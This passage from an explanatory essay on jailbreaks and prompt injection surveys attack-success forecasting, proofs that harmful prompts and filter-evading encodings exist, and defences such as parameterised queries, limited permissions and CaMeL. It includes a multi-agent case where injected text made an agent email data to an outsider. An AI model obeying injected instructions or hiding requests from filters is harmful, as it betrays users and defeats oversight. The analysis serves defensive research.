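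Other researchers had reported that success eventually rises even faster, with the share of unbroken requests falling exponentially. Biroli attributes this to the small number of requests tested. Once attacks have broken all but the hardest request, the curve describes only that one. The long-run forecast therefore depends on the hardest requests in the test set, and a larger set would probably contain harder ones.

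Neither formula can show whether every request would eventually draw a harmful reply. In the power law, the success rate approaches 100 per cent for any positive *b*, and Biroli's model assumes that every request has some chance of success. His main judge also wrongly flagged many replies as harmful. People agreed with only 14 per cent of its flags, compared with 79 per cent for a stricter judge. His formula still predicted the results well with the stricter judge's labels, but under those labels up to 43 of the 400 requests never drew a harmful reply.

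These tests used models from 2024 or small open ones, and newer models resist simple disguises far better. Franco's fixed disguises worked 17 times in 46,956 attempts against Fable 5. If every attempt had that chance of success, making 10,000 attempts on each request would still break about 97 per cent of requests. The chance almost certainly varies widely between requests, so the real figure would be lower, but one attempt per disguise is too few to estimate how much lower.

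An attacker can also combine repetition with another technique. When Hughes and colleagues put many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests before each prompt, the attack succeeded on 74 per cent of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet within 274 attempts instead of 6,000. A forecast based on the random changes alone would not have predicted this, because adding the examples changed how the attacks were generated.

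### Forecasting rare failures

The zero-failure bound treats all failed attacks alike, but some come closer to succeeding than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these differences to predict failures that had not yet appeared. For each prompt, they estimated the probability that it would get a particular harmful reply, even if the model almost always refused. They examined how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of prompts increases.

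Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare maxima such as record floods, suggests that for many distributions

$$-\log Q(n)\approx c\,n^{-d},$$

with constants *c* and *d* that the researchers fitted to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. Suppose *Q*(100) is one in a million and *Q*(1,000) is one in 10,000. The logarithm has shrunk by a third, and the formula has it shrink by another third for each further factor of ten. That gives about one in 460 for 10,000 prompts and one in 60 for 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts with one reply each would probably have shown no failure at all.

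Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude without refusal training write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances. They used up to 1,000 of the prompts to predict the highest risk among up to 90,000 others. Their predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and too low 34 per cent of the time. Predictions from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the riskiest, were too low 72 per cent of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, because estimating the chance of any harmful answer takes many more samples. In a smaller test that sampled complete answers, they correctly predicted three times out of four whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time.

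The forecasts can also help a developer choose between attacker models. With a fixed budget, the developer might buy 50,000 attacks from a cheap model or 5,000 from a better one. Choosing by forecast was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for always choosing whichever option was right more often. When the two options' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79 per cent of the time.

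All of this assumes that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ, and they acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt their prompts to the model. The method can therefore estimate what a generator would find with 100 times as many attempts, but not what a different generator would find, such as one of the trained attackers in Burzyński and colleagues' experiment.

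### A proof that harmful prompts exist

Some researchers have tried to prove that no amount of training can close every gap. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a language model as a mixture of two components,

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+,$$

where *P*<sub>+</sub> behaves well, *P*<sub>−</sub> behaves badly and α is the weight of the bad component before anyone enters a prompt. For the tutor, *P*<sub>−</sub> might be a component that hands out answers. After a prompt *s*, the odds that the tutor behaves like *P*<sub>−</sub> are

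$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

A text that the bad component would be much more likely to write than the good one therefore shifts the model towards bad behaviour.

The theorem has three main assumptions. The weight α has to be greater than zero. The bad component has to behave badly after every possible prompt. The two components also have to remain distinguishable, so that each further sentence from the bad component raises the logarithm of the odds by more than some fixed amount β on average. There is then a prompt that makes the model behave almost as badly as *P*<sub>−</sub>, with a length in sentences of at most

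$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log 4\right),$$

where ε is how far the behaviour may still fall short of the bad component's.

Reducing α helps little, because the number of sentences an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Suppose α is two in a billion and β is 5, so that each sentence multiplies the odds of the bad component by about 150. Four sentences then make the two components about equally likely, and a fifth makes the bad one about 150 times as likely as the other. If training made the bad component 1,000 times rarer, the attacker would need only about 1.4 more sentences.

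Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 models, using attitudes such as disagreeableness instead of forbidden information. They could not extract the bad component, so they fine-tuned a copy of the model to behave badly and prompted the original with sentences the copy wrote. The 13-billion-parameter chat model began to behave badly after about three sentences, as their estimates of α and β had predicted.

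Deployed models very probably meet the first assumption, since training rarely makes an unwanted reply completely impossible. Whether they meet the other two is unknown. Any model can be written as a mixture, but nobody has shown that a current model contains a component that stays bad in every context. Training a model to recover after it has begun to comply, one aim of circuit breaking, makes such a component less likely. The proof also leaves out separate filters and covers only the model's next sentence, while a jailbreak for dangerous instructions needs a long and correct answer. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could in theory protect a model, but current models accept prompts far longer than a few sentences.

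### A proof about filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some models cannot be protected by any efficient filter on their prompts. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which takes little work to make but a long time to solve. In a common version, the solver squares a number, divides the result by a large number *n*, keeps the remainder, and repeats the process many times, starting each time from the last remainder. Extra processors do not help because each step needs the result of the one before, but the puzzle's maker knows the prime factors of *n* and can use them to take a shortcut.

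The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker makes a puzzle and encrypts a forbidden request, using the solution as the key.
2. The attacker hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in a harmless text, such as a letter about bread, by letting them determine the choice between equally natural words.
3. The filter, which has much less computing time than the model, cannot solve the puzzle or distinguish the letter from an ordinary one.
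4. The model recovers the hidden data from the choice of words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, that there are many possible harmless prompts, and that the filter runs significantly faster than the model and has no access to its internal workings. Many deployed filters meet the last condition, because a filter that needed as much compute as the model would be impractical. The linear probes at Anthropic and Google do not meet it, because they read the activations of the model they guard.

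Step 4 is the least realistic part. The theorem shows that a model *exists* for which filtering fails, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is contrived. An ordinary chatbot doesn't search letters about bread for hidden puzzles. A user would have to explain the procedure in the prompt, where a filter could detect it, and Anthropic's first input classifiers blocked any attempt to set up a code. Much more powerful filters also fail in two further versions of the theorem, but in those the model shares a secret key with the attacker or publishes a key for attackers to use, so somebody would have to sabotage the model first.

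Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses have foreshadowed real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. A milder form of the gap between model and filter already exists. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.5 could read some ciphers that Haiku 4.5, the basis of one of Anthropic's filters, could not. Better training of the filter can reduce this difference in skill, but training cannot remove the difference in computing time on which the theorem depends.

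A related theorem covers filters on the model's output, even those that use more computing time than the model. It assumes that no efficient program can detect the harm in a reply. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that saves money by subtly excluding certain kinds of customer. They note that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise, as with the answer to question 7.

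## How attacks in language differ from attacks on code

Ordinary software, like a language model, accepts far more inputs than anyone could test, but its developers can permanently rule out some kinds of attack. They often have more exact ways than language model developers to decide what counts as a valid attack, detect a successful one, measure testing progress and check a repair. The fix for SQL injection is the clearest example of an exact repair.

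### SQL injection and its repair

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to many databases. Suppose a school's website lets pupils look up a mark by typing a surname. The website inserts the name into a command:

```
SELECT mark FROM results WHERE pupil = '[name]'
```

This works for a pupil called Lee. For a pupil called O'Brien, the database receives

```
SELECT mark FROM results WHERE pupil = 'O'Brien'
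```

The apostrophe in O'Brien closes the quotation too early. The database reads the name as O, tries to parse the rest as part of the command, and reports an error. Someone else could type an apostrophe on purpose and follow it with valid SQL. If the added text is a condition that is true for every pupil, the website displays the whole school's marks.

A parameterised query leaves a gap for the name:

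```
SELECT mark FROM results WHERE pupil = ?
```

1. The website sends this command to the database.
2. The database works out which table to search, which column to compare and what to return.
3. The website sends the name separately.
4. The database compares the name with the names in the table.

By step 3 the database has finished reading the command, so it treats an apostrophe in the name as part of the name. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a web security organisation, gives an example in which the database looks for a user whose name is the complete text of the attack.

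If *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>2</sub> are the two halves of the unsafe command, *q* is the command with the gap, and *v* is what the user types, the difference is

$$\text{unsafe: }\ \mathrm{run}\big(\mathrm{parse}(q_1\,v\,q_2)\big)\qquad\qquad \text{safe: }\ \mathrm{run}\big(\mathrm{parse}(q),\,v\big).$$

In the safe version, *v* plays no part in the parsing, so no value of *v* can change what the command does. This holds even for attacks that nobody has written, and the developer did not have to generate any.

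The guarantee is narrow, however. Table names, column names and sort order can't go in the gap, so OWASP recommends accepting only values from a fixed list for these. The query also runs as the developer wrote it, even if the design is wrong. If Lee types O'Brien's name, the safe version returns O'Brien's mark unless a separate check of Lee's permissions prevents it.

Developers also have to apply the fix. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), David C writes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when few websites had mitigated the risk, and that they are now rare on websites after a decade of compromises led to better practices. OWASP still calls the vulnerabilities very common. Either way, they persist mostly where developers have not applied a known fix.

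### One stream of tokens

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads people who know web security to expect prompt injection to have an equally reliable fix.

His example is a system that asks a language model whether a job applicant's CV meets the requirements. An applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. This looks like the apostrophe trick, since text that should have been data acts as an instruction. But the database has a stage at which it reads commands, and a developer can keep the name out of that stage. A language model computes only

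$$p_\theta(\text{next token}\mid \text{instructions},\ \text{CV},\ \text{reply so far}),$$

and no separate stage settles the instructions before the CV arrives. The words of the CV have to influence the reply, or the model couldn't assess the applicant.

Developers can put markers around the CV, and a filter can stop applicants from forging them, as in StruQ. This separation is exact, but the model's response to the text between the markers still depends on its training, and nobody can check that response for every possible CV. In David C's view, marking the data, training the model to give it less authority and trying to detect injections all impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one.

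He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that uses its own privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Developers can usually fix such a program, but he argues that they can only make attacks on a language model less likely and less damaging. He adds that they should perhaps not use one where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

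*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) goes further, conjecturing that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. Neither work proves this. Nothing in the design of language models guarantees the separation, but a well-trained model could still fail very rarely. That is a weak standard in a field where parameterised queries reliably keep data separate from database commands, and an attacker who can retry needs only one success. Simon Willison writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that catching 95 per cent of attacks is "very much a failing grade" in web application security.

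Jailbreaks are even less like SQL injection. A pupil who asks the homework tutor for a play is entitled to give it instructions, and the harm is in what the request means, so perfectly separating instructions from data would not stop the attack.

### Fuzzing and its two signals

Parameterised queries repair a flaw that developers already understand. To find unknown flaws, they often use fuzzing, which is the closest equivalent in software testing to generating attacks on a model. American Fuzzy Lop's *The afl-fuzz approach* describes the method of a well-known fuzzer, usually called AFL. Take a program that reads recipe files and works out the quantities for one person. AFL would test it roughly as follows:

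1. It loads a few sample recipes into a queue.
2. It takes the next file from the queue and tries to shorten it without changing how the program behaves.
3. It makes many altered copies, for example by flipping bits or deleting parts.
4. It runs the program on each copy and records which parts of the code run.
5. If a copy makes the program do something new, AFL adds it to the queue and later alters it further. It also keeps a record of inputs that crash the program.

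AFL counts a jump from one block of code to another as new if no earlier input has caused it. If one input takes the program through blocks A, B, C, D and E, and a later one takes it through A, B, D, C and E, the second runs the same five blocks but makes three new jumps. AFL also records roughly how often each jump occurs.

An experiment in AFL++'s *Technical Details*, which describes an older version of the fuzzer, shows that this signal makes a large difference. The target was the program GNU patch, and the fuzzer began with a single text file.

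| What the fuzzer kept for further changes | Different jumps reached |
|---|---:|
| Starting file only | 163 |
| No guidance, one round | 205 |
| No guidance, many rounds | 265 |
| Inputs that reached new blocks | 1,130 |
| Inputs that caused new jumps | 2,070 |
| Inputs that caused new jumps or new counts | 2,597 |

The search methods for language models also need a signal that a failed attempt has made progress, but they get it from the model's token probabilities or a judge's score. Counting branches would be almost useless because a language model performs nearly the same operations whatever the text, so the first harmless prompt already runs almost all of its code. A refusal and a harmful reply differ in the numbers that pass through that code.

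The second signal is the crash. Testers can make this signal more sensitive with a tool such as Address Sanitizer, which stops a program as soon as it touches memory it should not use. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, call the tool a "perfect crash oracle". When Claude Opus 4.6 searched Firefox for memory errors, Anthropic sent 112 of the model's findings to the browser's developers, and all were real.

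None of the 112 reports was false, but the true rate of false reports could still be as high as about 2.6 per cent. By comparison, people rejected 78 per cent of the flags from one judge of language in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. As successful attacks become rarer, a judge's false alarms come to outnumber its real findings. A test with no false alarms remains useful even when a program has only one flaw left.

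The test is exact only for the errors it covers. The school website doesn't crash when it reveals everyone's marks, so a fuzzer that looked only for crashes would miss the SQL injection. Rating a flaw's severity also takes judgement. In 89 per cent of 198 reports, professional reviewers gave exactly the same severity rating as Claude Mythos Preview, the model Carlini and colleagues tested.

A crash also gives the developer a specific fault to repair. Suppose the recipe program crashes when a file lists a recipe as serving zero people, because the program divides by that number. The developer can find the line that divides and add a check before it. Running the file again confirms the repair, and reading the code shows that no file can now make that line divide by zero. A developer who finds a play that defeats the tutor has no such line to change. Training on the play changes many of the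 model's weights slightly, and afterwards the developer can only estimate how often similar plays still work.

### What fuzzing leaves open

Fuzzing does not prove that a program is free of flaws. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) reports that fuzzer users ask what assurance they gain from a run that finds nothing, and when they can safely stop.

*STADS* (2018) offers a partial answer by estimating the chance that the next input will do something new, using the same family of methods as the Good–Turing estimate. That chance is also an upper bound on the probability that the next input will reveal a new vulnerability. In one run, the estimate had fallen to about 2 in 100 million after 100 hours. At that rate, a fuzzer running 1,000 inputs per second would still discover something new about every 14 hours on average.

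Progress in fuzzing also slows over time. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites experiments in which coverage grew with the logarithm of time. If fuzzing from hour 10 to hour 100 covers 200 new branches, covering the next 200 takes until hour 1,000. The paper also cites a strong correlation between coverage and the number of bugs found, and a finding that existing methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk.

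Coverage can miss flaws like one in FFmpeg, a program that many services use to process video. FFmpeg's decoder numbers the sections, or slices, of each frame. In one table, 65,535 marks a position that does not yet belong to any slice. Real videos have only a few slices per frame, but a specially made file can have so many that one of them gets this number. The decoder then treats an empty position as part of that slice and writes outside its memory.

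The flaw became exploitable in 2010. According to Carlini and colleagues, every fuzzer and human reviewer missed it until Claude Mythos Preview found it in 2026. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that automated tests had run the faulty line five million times. None of those runs used the number that triggers the flaw. AFL's execution counts might not have helped much, because AFL groups all counts of 128 or more together. It could therefore treat a file with 60,000 slices as no more promising than one with 200.

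A video decoder has at least as many possible inputs as a chatbot, and in both cases an attacker may find one that the generator missed. Flaws in code are easier to deal with once found, because a memory checker can confirm the flaw and the developer can check the repair.

### Malware that must still run

Some attacks on code target a learned classifier, which makes them more like jailbreaks. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) altered malicious Android apps until a malware detector classified them as harmless.

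The detector, DREBIN, turns each app into a list of features, such as the permissions it requests and the web addresses it contains, and computes a weighted sum. An attacker could easily calculate which features to change, but would then have to build a real program with those features, which is harder. Adding one innocent feature may require code that brings in several other features, some of which may look suspicious.

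Pierazzi and colleagues describe four constraints on such attacks:

- Which changes the attacker can make. They allowed themselves only to add code, so that nothing the malware needed would disappear.
- What the program must still do. A series of tests can compare its behaviour before and after the change.
- Whether the result looks plausible to a person who inspects it.
- Whether the change survives routine processing, such as a tool that removes unused code.

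If *z* is the original app, *T* a series of changes, φ the step that extracts the features, and *f* a score that falls as the app looks more harmless, the attacker's problem is

$$\min_{T} f\big(\varphi(T(z))\big)\quad\text{subject to all four constraints.}$$

This resembles the inner maximum in adversarial training, with an explicitly defined permitted set. For text, the corresponding set contains everything that serves the aim of a seed request, and no program can decide exactly what belongs in it. A tester can check whether an altered app still works by running it, but needs a person or a judge to determine whether a play about question 7 is still a request for the answer.

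A program with a few random changes to its code will probably not run, but most readers and most language models can still follow a request with several misspelled words. This is why Best-of-N can use thousands of random spellings.

The contrast has limits, because a programmer can also write the same program in endless ways, and no general method can decide whether two programs do the same thing. The tests therefore show only that an app behaved as before in the cases tried. For their attack, Pierazzi and colleagues mainly relied on a construction that keeps the added code from ever running, then checked that each app installed and started.

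The constraints did not protect the detectors either. The researchers inserted pieces of code from harmless apps into the malware. The modified malware evaded DREBIN and a hardened version of it every time, not counting cases where the code-editing tool failed. Most apps took less than 100 seconds to modify. The hardened version forced attackers to change more features, but this added little difficulty, presumably because one piece of borrowed code can add many features.

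The researchers assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detectors, which real attackers may not. Even so, the result shows that attacks on code aren't always easier to stop. Unlike a parameterised query, DREBIN relies on a boundary learned from examples, as a jailbreak filter does, and an attacker can search for the places where that boundary is wrong.

An altered malicious app still has to do its harm when it runs, however innocent it looks, so a system that restricts what apps can do may stop it without recognising it. Designers of language systems can use the same approach.

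### Fixed formats and limited permissions

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes six ways to keep untrusted data from controlling an agent. In one of them, the model can only choose from a fixed list of actions. For example, a library's assistant might only be able to renew a book, reserve one or give the opening hours, so the worst a malicious message could do is make it choose the wrong action from that list.

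OWASP gives similar advice for the parts of a database command that cannot use parameters. If a user chooses a list's sort order, the website should convert the choice to true or false, then insert its own text for that value. A number or a yes-or-no value can be wrong, but it cannot contain an instruction. OpenAI's format rules for GPT-Red's attacks restrict an attacker similarly, but they apply to a test, and a real system has to enforce its own format rules.

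Restricting permissions limits the damage when an attack succeeds. OWASP advises giving each part of a website only the access it needs, so a login page might be able to read passwords but not delete them. For language models, David C recommends a rule that came out of a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. While reading a stranger's email, an assistant could then use only the tools that the user would let a stranger use.

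David C calls both measures deterministic safeguards. Ordinary code enforces them, so they work the same way however an attacker words the email. He contrasts them with lists of forbidden phrases, which fail because an attacker can always rephrase. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, since attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failed attempts may reveal them.

### How CaMeL separates data from control

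CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, combines several of these ideas. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. CaMeL builds on Willison's proposal to use two language models, one that plans and one that reads.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to look up the baking time on a bread recipe page and send it to Anna. The planning model receives this request but never the page. It writes a short program, which might look like this:

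```
page = open_page(recipe_address)
minutes = reader("baking time in minutes", page)
send_message("Anna", minutes)
```

The second model is the reader, which receives the page and any injected text in it but has no tools. An ordinary program then carries out the plan line by line and tracks where each value came from. Before each tool call, the program can check the call against a security policy, such as one that allows private information to go only to people entitled to read it.

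If the page contains an instruction for AI systems to email the user's contacts to a stranger, only the reader receives it, and the reader can't send email. The plan already exists, so the text can't add a step. At most, it can affect which planned steps run, if the plan contains a choice. Parameterised queries work similarly, since the database settles the command before the untrusted text arrives. Security researchers call this property control-flow integrity.

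As with the query, the value can still be wrong. The injected text might make the reader return 400 minutes instead of 40, and Anna would receive the wrong time. The policies reduce this risk where a wrong value could do serious harm, such as a payment to the wrong account, but someone has to write them.

### CaMeL's protection and its cost

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without security policies on MultiAgentDojo, which extends the AgentDojo benchmark to systems of several agents. With five language models, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent of the time when each agent used it.

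The remaining failures matter more than their number suggests, because the researchers also found a design weakness when several agents work together. In their example, a user wanted a summary of some job applicants sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicants' database, a second coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. An injection in the database could not change the first two agents' plans. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its instruction to the third agent, whose planning model treated the whole instruction as a trusted request. The third agent then also emailed the summary to an outside address.

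This repeats the mistake on the school website, which inserted untrusted text into a command. The researchers' repair, multi-CaMeL, is also familiar. It passes instructions and untrusted values between agents separately, and the planning model never sees the values. Attacks on it succeeded 0.0 per cent of the time, though its guarantee applies only to the boundary that is enforced. The researchers also show that, under mild assumptions, protecting each agent on its own cannot guarantee control-flow integrity for a system of several agents if any tool returns untrusted data.

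An agent protected by CaMeL completes fewer tasks. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested several defences on newly generated cases. Attacks succeeded in 17.5 per cent of cases without a defence and in 2.5 per cent with CaMeL, the lowest rate of any defence tested. But CaMeL's utility, a measure of how well the agent still did its users' tasks, was only 27.5 per cent. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove injections from the input, let through 7.5 per cent of attacks and kept a utility of 90 per cent.

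These results do not show that PromptArmor is the better choice. All the rates are multiples of 2.5 per cent, as they would be with 40 cases, so the difference in security may be one successful attack versus three. The loss of utility is much harder to attribute to chance. A filter that does well on a given set of attacks may do much worse when an attacker adapts to it, as the filters that Nasr and colleagues tested did.

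Peters-Gill and colleagues are more favourable, calling CaMeL's loss of utility on AgentDojo comparatively modest. They also found that multi-CaMeL tended to lose less utility as models became more capable, presumably because stronger models write better plans. The loss probably also depends heavily on the task. CaMeL is better suited to looking up a baking time, where the planner can set out every step in advance, than to a task that depends on the contents of an email.

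*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives another awkward case. A user asks an agent to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send $50. The payment details have to come from an untrusted page, and a strict policy would forbid using them to decide where the money goes. The paper's proposed agent can approve such a flow in advance, but each exception weakens the guarantee.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that generates injections adapted to each defence, using only information about which attempts succeeded. The most dangerous tasks were those in which the user let the content determine the action. Attacks on these tasks worked much more often than attacks on tasks in which the user named the action. Ma, Li and colleagues note that typical users often leave details open.

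Five defences had stopped nearly all of the benchmark's fixed attacks on an agent based on GPT-4o mini. The adaptive attacks got past four of them, including the filter PIGuard, against which their success rate rose from zero to 28 per cent. The exception was Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls. This supports the case for controlling actions, but such a defence depends on a clear account of what the user wants, which the user has not given in these tasks.

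### Why harmful answers are harder to constrain

These designs protect actions because a program can check an action exactly. Before an agent sends an email, for example, the program can compare the recipient with a list without interpreting the text. An agent also has a limited number of tools, so a developer can write a rule for each one.

A program can check much less about an answer in ordinary language than about code. If the plan includes summarizing a bread recipe, CaMeL cannot keep an attacker's praise for a brand of flour out of the summary. A program can check that the summary is shorter than 200 words, but not that it is fair to other brands.

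The separation does not help against jailbreaks, because the attack is in the user's request, which CaMeL's planning model trusts. When the pupil asks for a play, the planner can produce a valid plan for writing it.

Limited permissions help a little. If the school doesn't give the tutor access to other pupils' marks, no jailbreak can extract them. The school can also withhold the answer key, but a capable tutor can work out the answer to question 7, and it needs that ability to help the pupil. A developer can likewise deny a model access to a stored secret much more easily than to knowledge the model learned in training.

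A fixed format would be more effective. The school could have teachers write five hints for each question and let the model only choose one. No play, poem or crossword could then get the answer out of the model, provided the hints did not contain it. But the tutor could no longer respond to mistakes the teachers had not expected, and responding to those is the main reason to use a language model.
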